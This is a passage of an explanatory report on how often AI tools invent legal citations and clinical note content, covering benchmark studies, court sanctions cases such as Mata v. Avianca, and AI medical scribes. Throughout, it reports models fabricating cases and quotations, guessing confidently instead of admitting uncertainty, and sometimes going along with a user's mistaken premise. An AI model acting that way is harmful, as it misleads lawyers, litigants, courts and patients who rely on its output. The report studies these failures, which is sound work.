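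Westlaw's AI had a high hallucination rate partly because its long answers gave it more chances to make a mistake, according to LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024). But length accounts for less than half of the gap between Westlaw and Lexis+ AI. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's, with no change in its errors per word, about 31% of its complete answers would have contained a hallucination, compared with Westlaw's 44%. Ask Practical Law AI wrote the shortest answers but had the highest hallucination rate among complete answers.

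The products list the documents they retrieve, so Magesh and colleagues could often work out why a tool had hallucinated. The table shows how often each cause contributed to a tool's hallucinations, some of which had more than one cause.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply (wrong court, wrong statute, overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
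| The model misread or misreasoned from the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI failed most often at the search stage. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal law, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Westlaw's tool more often found a relevant case and then misreported it. It cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral has recovered part of the loan money, but the Court had held the opposite. It also described the Nebraska Supreme Court as having reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which no state court can do.

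Some errors were hard for even a careful reader to spot. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software removed citations to cases flagged as bad law but left the sentences that relied on them. If so, readers had no source to check for the claims most likely to be false.

The tools were most accurate on the false-premise questions and less accurate on the kinds of question lawyers ask in practice. The grading may explain part of the difference. For the false-premise questions only, Magesh and colleagues also accepted a refusal as correct if the tool reported finding no relevant sources.

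Both companies objected. In Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, Jeff Pfeifer of LexisNexis, which owns Law360, complained that the researchers had not contacted the company and said its own data suggested "a much lower rate". According to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), he also said the company validates the authorities its tool cites. That check can catch an invented case but not a real one that fails to support the answer. The rate is quite possibly lower on ordinary queries, since Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions and do not present 17% as an estimate for everyday use. But they note that the companies had published no clear evidence of their tools' reliability.

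Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. Its spokesperson told Law360 that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for research into cases and statutes, and that Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was "the right tool for this work". The company had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool, but granted it after the first results came out. The Westlaw tool hallucinated on 33% of the questions, nearly twice the rate of Ask Practical Law AI.

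The age of the products is a better reason for caution. The researchers ran the questions between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon afterwards. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with care for this reason. It also mentions an April 2026 federal appeals court decision that found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. The decision is evidence that newer tools still make errors, but a single brief cannot show how often.

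### Eight generations of ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues tested whether newer models invent fewer citations by giving the same 92 prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, which came out in late 2025. Each prompt asked for a legal document similar to a filing in which a court had found invented citations. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, and the researchers looked up all of them in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions.

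A citation counted as hallucinated if no such case existed, or if the volume and page belonged to a case with another name. One citation, for instance, gave the name *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* but the volume and page of *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*. The test did not cover whether the case supported the argument, so the rates are minimums and are not directly comparable with the 17% to 33% for the research tools.

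The rate fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024. It then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, and the difference between that model and the August 2024 release of GPT-4o is statistically significant (p = 0.001). Liu and colleagues do not establish a cause. A shift from famous cases to obscure ones does not explain the pattern well, because GPT-4o cited the least famous cases and had the lowest rate. The median case it cited had as few as 105 citations from other cases, compared with over 500 for GPT-3.5.

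The newer models also put more citations in each document, which adds to the checking work even if the error rate stays the same. If 2% of citations are false, a brief with 10 citations contains 0.2 false ones on average, and a brief with 30 contains 0.6. The person checking the longer brief has three times as many cases to look up and three times as many chances to miss a false one. Obscure cases also take longer to verify.

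Even a low error rate per citation can leave many documents with a false citation. The models averaged about 11 citations per document. If errors were independent, a rate of 1.23% would put at least one false citation in 13% of documents that long, and a rate of 6.57% would do so in 53%. The real shares are probably somewhat lower because false citations tend to cluster in the same documents.

All eight models were the default in the free version of ChatGPT when they were current, so they are a sensible choice for studying what people without lawyers are likely to use. Liu and colleagues think many lawyers use them too. The experiment did not test OpenAI's paid models or any models from the past year. It shows that progress has not been steady, but it does not show that progress has stopped.

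### When the right case is not available

A model that cannot find a case does little harm if it says so. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested whether 21 models could name the right cases without searching. It turned 1,000 US court opinions into research questions and asked for the cases each court had cited. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100.

That score is less bad than it sounds, because a real and relevant case counted as wrong if the court had not cited it, and few lawyers could reproduce an opinion's citations from memory. How the models failed is more informative. Chen and colleagues examined all the answers that scored 40 or less, including those from a related task of identifying a case from its facts. For 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of these answers named a specific case instead of admitting uncertainty.

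The models had been instructed to list citations directly, which did little to discourage guessing. Chen and colleagues therefore told three small open models not to guess if they were unsure of a citation. The share of poor answers that named a specific case fell from 100% to 63% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 90% to 70% for Qwen3-14B, but only from 100% to 98% for Mistral 7B. None of the three became noticeably better at finding the right cases.

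In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) ran a cleaner test on newer models in October 2026. It uses the 5,314 test items of CaseHOLD, a larger collection of passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites a case and summarises its holding in brackets, and the model has to pick the missing summary from five options. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 items replaced the right holding with one from another case. The replacements were no closer in wording to the right answer than the ordinary wrong options, so these items were not unusually deceptive.

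When the correct holding was removed from the answer choices, the six generative models still chose a wrong one in 38% to 86% of items. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate, and GPT-4o-mini, by far the oldest model, had the highest. Two recent models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, chose a wrong holding in 81% and 67% of items.

Most of the six models are cheap ones rather than their makers' best, and Demir ran those that can reason before answering at their lowest reasoning setting. More reasoning might improve the results, though Demir cites earlier research in which training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. The test also offered "none of these" as a choice. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for a supporting case usually doesn't give it that option, so abstaining may be harder in practice.

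Cautious models can also abstain when there is a right answer. Demir also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of these, Jev, chose a holding in only 30% of the items where none was right. But it also abstained on 26% of the items that had a right answer, while every generative model abstained on fewer than 8% of them.

Combining the two kinds of model worked better than using either alone. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model called pplx-decider agreed, and sent the remaining items to a person. This cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% of all items, but raised unnecessary reviews from 3.0% to 12.7%. Per 100 items, that is 9 fewer wrong citations and about 10 more unnecessary reviews, which is worthwhile for anyone who considers a false citation in a court filing even slightly worse than an unnecessary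 review.

### Other countries, and the models of late 2026

Most of these tests concern American case law, which is abundant online. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, tested three freely available models on the GDPR and on Saudi Arabia's data protection law, which is much less widely discussed. When asked which article governs a given matter, the models were right on 94% to 100% of the GDPR questions but only 7% to 40% of the Saudi ones. On those Saudi questions, 60% to 77% of their answers cited a false article.

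Asking in Arabic instead of English made no consistent difference, so the models' weakness was in the law, not the language. The models gave 91% of their false citations a confidence of at least 0.8 out of 1, so their confidence was no guide to accuracy. They did especially badly on deadlines that appear in the Saudi implementing regulations but not in the law itself. In six of nine answers, they attributed these deadlines to an article of the law. The figures are rough because usage limits on the free services allowed Alrajeh to collect only 372 of 720 planned answers.

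*NitiBench+* (November 2026) reports much better results for the newest models. It tests 33 models on Thai law, and in one part of the test they must give every citation from memory.

| Model | Invented sections | Sections cited |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 | 6,157 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 | 4,940 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 | 3,692 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 3 | 3,995 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 4 | 4,489 |

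All 13 proprietary models invented almost no citations or none at all. Some smaller open models invented many, including Qwen3-8B, which made up 19.2% of its citations. In one case, training a model for legal work helped only a little, reducing the share of invented citations from 14.9% for GLM 5.3 Flash to 11.1% for the adapted version.

These results are a reason not to assume that the leading models of late 2026 invent statutes as often as older ones did, even outside the countries whose law dominates the web. But the count covers only citations to laws or sections that do not exist. Statutes number their sections in sequence, so a wrong number will often belong to a real section on another subject, and the count misses those errors. In Alrajeh's test, 40% of the wrong citations on answerable questions about the Saudi law were within three articles of the right one.

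Models may also recall statutes more accurately than cases. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, had three older models write 189 essays. A law graduate checked the essays and found hallucinations in 14.8% of the 2,575 mentions of statutes and 66.9% of the 441 mentions of precedents. Giving the models the relevant statutes along with sample answers helped. For OpenAI's o3, the overall rate was 30.8% with sample answers alone and 22.8% when the statutes were added. The near-zero rates in Thailand therefore cannot be assumed to apply to American case law, where a citation consists of a name, a volume and a page that follow no predictable order.

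### AI tools compared with lawyers

An error rate of 17% or 33% is hard to judge without knowing how often lawyers are wrong. *VLAIR*, an October 2025 report by the benchmarking company Vals AI, compares AI tools with lawyers. Large US law firms contributed 200 research questions with model answers. Three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers answered the questions. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any resource except generative AI.

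Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing whether a lawyer or an AI product had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity and presentation for 10%. Overall, the AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT matched the legal products on accuracy, at about 80%, but its sources scored an average of six points lower than theirs.

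Vals AI also reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers won by an average of 9 points on the questions where they did better. Those margins would imply an overall AI lead of about 21 points, but the main results show a lead of 5 to 9 points. The question-by-question comparison may use the best AI answer to each question, which no single product could match.

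The Vals results are compatible with the high hallucination rates because the two studies score answers differently. Magesh and colleagues count a whole answer as hallucinated if it contains one false statement, while the Vals graders could give partial credit. Even with partial credit, the AI products lost about a fifth of the marks for accuracy. The lawyers had fewer scores of zero, and Vals AI believes they lost marks because their short answers often left out points in the reference answer. A lawyer's answer that omits a supporting argument may get the same mark as a chatbot's answer that misstates a holding, although a court would treat the two errors very differently.

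The two studies also tested different products more than a year apart. Vals AI collected its answers in July 2025. Companies had to agree to take part and could withdraw before publication. According to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in, and a third large company, vLex, withdrew. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* also notes that the market leaders were missing. The finding that AI tools outperformed lawyers therefore can't be extended to Lexis+ AI or Westlaw's tool, whose current versions may be better or worse than the products Vals AI tested.

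Magesh and colleagues also looked for difficult areas, such as rules on which courts disagree, while the law firms aimed for everyday work. Vals AI told the products which jurisdiction to search. Scores were 14 points lower on average on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. The lawyers beat the AI products on four of the ten types of question. A tool could outscore a lawyer on routine research and still mislead one on a contested point.

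Both studies also used questions prepared by someone with legal training. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that such tests measure the best a model can do. People who represent themselves in court often bury the important facts in a long story, leave some out or start from a mistaken idea of the law. When Lou and Shin altered law exam questions to imitate some of these problems, three models performed worse. Their experiment was small, but about three-quarters of the twenty million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve at least one person without a lawyer.

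## What do court records of invented citations show?

Judges' decisions are the main evidence of what happens when someone files a citation invented by a model, but they cover only the errors that somebody noticed. The best-known is from *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in which a New York lawyer relied on ChatGPT.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. His lawyers needed cases to support an argument that a bankruptcy had paused the deadline.

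Steven Schwartz did the research. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filings because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. Their firm's research subscription gave only limited access to federal cases, so Schwartz tried ChatGPT, which he assumed was a kind of search engine. According to Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), he first told it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline, and it did so without citing any cases. He then asked for case law, for specific holdings and for more cases, and ChatGPT invented them. The main events followed over the next four months:

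- **March 1:** LoDuca filed the brief under penalty of perjury. He had checked its style but had not read any of the cases.
- **March 15:** Avianca replied that it could not find most of the cases. LoDuca passed the reply to Schwartz without reading it.
- **April 11 and 12:** The court, which had also searched without success, ordered LoDuca to produce nine of the decisions.
- **April 25:** LoDuca, who had obtained extra time by falsely claiming to be on vacation, filed what he said were copies or excerpts of eight of them. Six were inventions.
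- **May 25:** After the court had ordered LoDuca to show why it should not sanction him, Schwartz admitted that the cases came from ChatGPT.

One of the six invented opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, named three real judges. It first described a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then a complaint by Anish Varghese that an airline had turned him away from an overbooked flight. The volume and page number in its citation belonged to a different case. Judge P. Kevin Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Schwartz had not told anyone that he had looked for the full opinion and failed to find it.

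Because the court had raised sanctions itself, careless research was not enough and Castel had to find bad faith. He found it mainly because the lawyers had ignored warning signs and misled the court. He wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had admitted the problem after Avianca's reply or the April orders. They never withdrew the brief. On June 22, he imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion.

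The invented cases kept spreading after they were known to be false. The lawyers' defence counsel accidentally listed three of them as authorities in a brief about the sanctions, then caught the mistake. Judge Castel appended the fake *Varghese* opinion to his decision, and Westlaw and Lexis both loaded its full text, with links to other fake cases. The text was gone within a few days, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

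### Charlotin's database

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, noticed that there was little data on such cases and began to collect them (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction.

Charlotin includes a decision in *AI Hallucination Cases* if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation is not enough. He makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved, and describes these as a judgment call. The hallucinated material does not have to be a citation. For example, in April 2023, two months before the *Mata* sanctions, Brazil's electoral court fined a lawyer 2,604 reais over an application that included a fable co-written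 with ChatGPT.

Charlotin sorts the errors into categories, mainly fabricated authorities, false quotations from real authorities, and real authorities that a party has misrepresented. In *Mata*, he lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. The ten fabricated cases are presumably the six invented opinions and four more cited in *Varghese*.

The database grew from 129 cases in about May 2025 (The Decoder, *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*) to 719 by January 2026 (Social Science Space, *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents*, 2026). Later totals were 1,455 on May 17 (Charlotin), 2,203 in October (Demir) and 2,334 on November 23 (Robert).

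In 933 of the 2,203 matters (42%), a party cited a real authority for something it does not support. Some of these filings also contained invented cases. Checking only that each case exists would therefore miss errors in at least some of the filings, and perhaps many.

### Are the cases becoming rarer?

The total can only rise, so the number of new decisions in each period is more informative. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to November 23. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. He also thinks hallucinations are not a major problem, since there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

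Better models are a plausible cause of the decline, since the newest ones rarely invented statutes in the Thai tests. But part of the decline is probably an artefact, because Charlotin finds many decisions late. His database had 719 entries in January 2026. Demir's figures imply that by October it had 939 from before 2026. Some of the extra 220 may date from the last weeks of 2025, but most were probably older decisions that he had not yet found. If he adds as many to the recent quarters, the 19% drop between the first and third quarters of 2026 could disappear. The fourth-quarter drop is larger, but the figures for that quarter are the least complete.

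Judges and lawyers are also looking harder for fake citations. A June 2026 ABA Journal article reports that judges have admonished lawyers for failing to spot fake citations in their opponents' filings. In at least two cases, judges refused to award fees or grant relief because lawyers had missed them. Courts have also become more willing to investigate. According to *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*, on the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog, a federal appeals court held in 2026 that it could ask lawyers to say who wrote a brief, whether they used AI and how they checked the citations, without violating attorney-client privilege.

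More checking should raise the count, so a decline that remained after late additions would be good evidence of real improvement. But the count could also fall as fake citations become familiar, because judges may deal with them in a sentence and Charlotin leaves out decisions that mention AI only in passing.

### Why the count is not an error rate

Nobody can calculate how often AI-assisted filings contain hallucinations, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, divides about 955 documented US cases by the roughly 40 million US cases filed since January 2023, which gives a rate of one in about 41,000. Clio warns that the true rate is almost certainly higher, because some false citations go unnoticed by both the judge and the other side.

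The denominator is also a problem because it includes cases in which nobody used AI. If, for illustration, parties used AI in a tenth of all cases, and courts documented one in twenty of the AI-assisted cases that contained a hallucination, then about one AI-assisted case in 200 would contain one. Other equally defensible assumptions would change this estimate by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

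Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions a proposal to make US courts report every AI-related sanction to a central office. This would give a more complete count of the errors that courts punish, but it would not show how many errors they miss or how many filings are written with AI.

Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, searched for every public Canadian decision between January 1, 2024 and March 10, 2026 in which a court or tribunal flagged a non-existent case. He found 111 decisions from 42 courts and tribunals, involving at least 211 non-existent cases. Seven of the decisions came in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026.

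In 54 of the 111 decisions, the court noted fictitious cases but did not identify them. If all 211 fictitious cases come from the other 57 decisions, those decisions average 3.7 each. The same average across all 111 decisions would give about 410 fictitious cases. This estimate still excludes invented cases that nobody noticed.

Unlike Charlotin's count, the Canadian one excludes real cases that a party misrepresented and includes 29 decisions in which the court did not establish that the fictitious cases came from AI. Both men have built citation checkers, which gives them an interest in the problem, although Charlotin plays it down.

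### Who files them

Most of the documented filings come from people who represent themselves. Vaquill AI, which sells legal data, produced the US figures in the table by analysing a download of Charlotin's database on October 12, 2026. The UK figures come from a barrister's own collection, described by Lee (2026) in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

| Collection | Entries | Self-represented | Lawyers |
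|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Charlotin) | 1,492 | 59% | 39% |
| United Kingdom (Lee) | 100 | 64% | 18% |
| Canada (Macintosh Zheng) | 111 | 78% | At most 22% |

Lee could not clearly place the remaining 18% of the UK entries in either group. He warns that the percentages do not show which group has the higher error rate, since that depends on how many filings each group makes. An entry in his collection also does not prove that anyone used AI.

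The US split between self-represented people and lawyers has barely changed in a year. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* used the same database in October 2025 and found 160 US cases involving self-represented people (58%) and 114 involving lawyers. Of the 129 firms and offices in the lawyers' cases, half were solo practices and another 40% had between two and 25 lawyers. Solo and small practices make up much of the American legal profession, so these shares alone do not show that small firms are more careless.

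Large firms have also submitted invented citations. In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's leading firms, apologised to a federal bankruptcy judge for invented citations and other AI errors, according to AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle*.

Usually nobody establishes which tool produced the error. Vaquill AI found a named tool in 117 of the 587 US entries that involved lawyers. About 57 of those named ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT has far more users than any legal research product, so these counts don't show which tool is safer.

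### A brief drafted with a legal research tool

*United States v. Farris*, mentioned earlier, is an appeals court decision about a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. John Farris had pleaded guilty in a drug case and was appealing the longer sentence he received for his leadership role. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had a staff member upload the trial court documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft. Howe then spent six hours adding to it.

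In *United States v. Farris* (2026), judges on the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit became suspicious of a brief when they saw that the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results". The court found that every problematic citation referred to a genuine authority, but that three quotations appeared neither in their cited sources nor anywhere else the court looked. The brief also stated that the court had reversed a similar sentence increase in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld the increase. In the other case the brief relied on, *United States v. Anthony*, the defendant had conceded that he was a director and supervisor.

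Howe admitted that AI had produced the quotations and that he had not checked them properly. He had no disciplinary record in 40 years of practice, and the judges appreciated his candour. They still removed him from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. They held that citing real cases did not excuse him, because the quotations were false and the arguments misleading. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

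### Invented law in a judge's order

In Georgia, false citations got past a trial judge and into a ruling. Hannah Payne, who was serving life plus 13 years for murder and other crimes, asked for a new trial. The prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, opposed the request with a brief that cited non-existent cases. According to Land (2026) in *Payne v. State*, Leslie also largely prepared the trial court's order denying the request.

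The errors came to light at a hearing of the state's Supreme Court in March 2026, when Chief Justice Nels Peterson told Leslie that the order cited at least five cases that do not exist, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Did a Clayton County prosecutor use artificial intelligence* (2026). At least five more citations did not support the point they were cited for, and three quotations were invented. Court TV's *Payne appeal sent back to trial court as justices sanction prosecutor* reports that Leslie blamed AI and identified 12 further errors herself.

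On May 5, the Supreme Court suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months and admonished her office. It cancelled the trial court's order and sent the case back for a new ruling. It also barred both sides from drafting the new order, according to The Initial Report (2026). That ban guards against a judge signing an order written by one party and so turning that party's false citations into an official ruling. The Supreme Court did not decide whether Payne deserves a new trial.

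### An arbitrator's award

In the Québec case, the citations at issue were in the decision itself. Michel Jeanniot, the sole arbitrator in a dispute between a care provider and a health authority, ruled for the authority in August 2025 and upheld a contract term that shortened the time limit for bringing a claim. The care provider's lawyers looked up his sources and found that three case citations led to completely different judgments, according to Gluckstein's *An Algorithm Is Not an Arbitrator*. Those three cases were his only authorities for the award's legal reasoning.

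The Québec Superior Court annulled the award on April 22, 2026. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment of an award because of AI-generated reasoning. The evidence that AI was responsible seems to have been indirect, since Practical Law's *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities* (2026) describes the cases as "likely" AI-generated. The court objected that Jeanniot had let AI decide the case, but it did not forbid arbitrators to use AI.

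The health authority won an award, then lost it because of the arbitrator's mistake. Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026) reports that the court gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

### How courts punish the errors

Sanctions range from a reminder to payments of more than $100,000. The table draws on Vaquill AI's summaries of court orders, UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*, Coale's *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use* (2026), and the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*.

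| Case | What the lawyers did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy appeal, Seventh Circuit | Filed many wrong or invented citations | A reminder to take care, over one judge's dissent |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit, 2026 | Filed invented citations, then gave evasive answers | $2,500 |
| *LeTennier*, New York | Filed 23 fake citations, many after a warning | $5,000 for the fake citations |
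| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, 2026 | Filed a correction without disclosing AI use | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |
| *People v. Crabill*, Colorado, 2023 | Found the problem, kept quiet, then blamed an intern | Suspension of a year and a day, with 90 days served |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, 2025–26 | Deleted fake cases but kept the legal claims they supported | $110,204 |

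The largest penalties are unusual. Among the 587 US entries that involved lawyers, Vaquill AI found a dollar amount in 158 and a professional sanction in 116. The median amount was $3,000, less than the $5,000 in *Mata*, so that case did not set a minimum. The amounts include orders to pay the other side's legal fees, not only fines.

A litigant can also lose the case. In June 2023, a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented person's complaint against the Federal National Mortgage Association and ordered the person to pay fees, according to Charlotin. The filings contained two invented cases, although the complaint may have had other faults.

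Judges often base the penalty partly on how lawyers respond once the error is found. In both *Fletcher* and *Lnu*, the court indicated that candour might have reduced the lawyers' sanctions. Yet many lawyers handle the correction badly. Masnick reports that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, replaced a brief containing fake cases with a "corrected" one that contained more. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who, after learning that his quotations did not exist, removed the quotation marks but left the false account of the cases in place.

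### Do sanctions deter?

Judging by the raw numbers, sanctions seem to have done little to deter invented citations. *Mata* was news around the world in 2023, but by Vaquill AI's count, US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 that year to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 as of October 12. Pfefferkorn notes that dozens of cases followed the American Bar Association's formal warning about AI in July 2024, and doubts that news stories and ethics opinions reach every lawyer who needs them.

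These numbers are weak evidence against deterrence, though, because AI use grew at the same time. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Without sanctions, there might have been many more fake citations. A real fall in late 2026 wouldn't prove that sanctions work either, since better models could also cause it.

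Individual cases are more informative about why deterrence might fail. Schwartz testified that he "just never thought" ChatGPT could make up a case, and a penalty cannot deter people from a risk they don't know about. Few lawyers can have that excuse by 2026, but knowing about the risk is not enough. The lawyer who only removed the quotation marks led his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had adopted an AI policy and trained over 200 of its staff. He had to pay $2,500, while the firm was not sanctioned.

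Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, and sanctions are least likely to deter them. They have no licence to lose, and many use AI because they cannot afford a lawyer. Ontario now requires parties to certify that every case they cite is authentic, but Macintosh Zheng expects people who do not know that AI invents cases to sign in good faith.

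## How often do AI tools invent medical content, and what harm has followed?

Anyone can read about an invented legal case in a published court decision, but patient records are confidential, and a false sentence in one can stay there unless the doctor or the patient notices it. Most of the medical evidence therefore comes from tests in which clinicians check a sample of a model's output. There are only a few reports of harm to real patients.

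The tests cover three uses of AI. Scribes and summarisers turn a consultation or a record into a note, and evaluators count the sentences or notes that contain errors. Other tools answer clinicians' questions, and evaluators count faulty answers. Chatbots also advise the public, and in that use the person's next action matters most. An error rate measured for one use is a poor estimate of the rate for another.

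### Notes written from a transcript

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) studied notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of mock consultations with family doctors. They ran 18 experiments with 25 notes each, mostly to compare prompts and procedures, and recruited 50 doctors to check the results. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, marking unsupported sentences as hallucinations and recording any clinically relevant omissions. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

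| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 191 | 1,712 |
| Published rate | 1.47% of sentences in the notes | 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts |
| Average per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |

There were nine omissions for every hallucination. The published omission rate is only a little over twice the hallucination rate because omissions were counted as a share of transcript sentences and hallucinations as a share of note sentences, and the transcripts had nearly four times as many sentences as the notes.

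Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to harm patients, because a larger share of hallucinations were major. This is true of a single error, but omissions may be the greater risk over a whole note, since the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. Omissions are probably also harder to catch, because the doctor has to remember what is missing.

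Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations. Another 30% were negations, in which the note contradicted a relevant fact. Most negations appeared in the plan, which sets out the next steps for patients and colleagues. Asgari and colleagues consider negations the most worrying kind because a reader who was not at the consultation may be unable to tell whether the note is correct.

The 1.47% figure averages procedures that worked well with others that worked badly, so it does not describe any one product. In one experiment, GPT-4 extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. This procedure produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. The average also seems to include 25 notes that clinicians wrote for comparison and a set that GPT-4 revised from deliberately flawed drafts.

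The best prompts did much better than the average. One produced a single major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes, and another produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions. These results are encouraging but imprecise, because if one note in 25 contains a major hallucination, the true rate could be from well under 1% to about 20%. The researchers also refined and tested the prompts on the same consultations, so the prompts may do worse on new ones. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the first prompts.

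### Scribes in real clinics

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis. An AI scribe drafted 7,545 notes for 31 doctors from real consultations, which are less tidy than mock ones. The doctors rated 356 of the drafts and found hallucinations in 11.5% of these and omissions in 18%. In another 9.3%, the scribe had wrongly included or misattributed something that was actually said.

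The doctors also rated each error from 0, for negligible risk, to 5, for potentially serious and imminent harm. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error rated 4 or 5. One told the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan. Another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 contained an error this serious before the doctor edited them.

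The 11.5% rate is a share of notes and the 1.47% rate is a share of sentences, so they can't be compared directly. The notes in the GPT-4 experiments averaged 29 sentences. If each sentence independently had a 1.47% chance of being hallucinated, about 35% of those notes would have contained at least one hallucination. The true share was probably lower, because errors cluster in some notes.

The Davis scribe may have been more accurate, but the checking was also less thorough. Doctors judged drafts from their own visits, typically about four hours afterwards, whereas the reviewers of the GPT-4 notes had a transcript and a second opinion. A doctor working from memory can easily miss an invented detail that sounds plausible, so 11.5% is more likely to be too low than too high.

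On average, individual doctors changed between 2% and 69% of the scribe's words. They left 15% of the drafts with available data unedited. They may still have read those drafts closely, since 68% of the rated drafts had no reported fault and may not have needed changes. The pilot did not measure how many errors remained in the signed notes.

*Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* reports that all 20 AI scribes approved in Ontario made some kind of error in tests. The results count products rather than notes, so if each product took two tests, the nine that fabricated content could have produced from nine to 18 notes with fabrications out of 40. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario found that evaluators had noted inaccuracies in most of the approved products during bidding, so the province approved them despite known errors.

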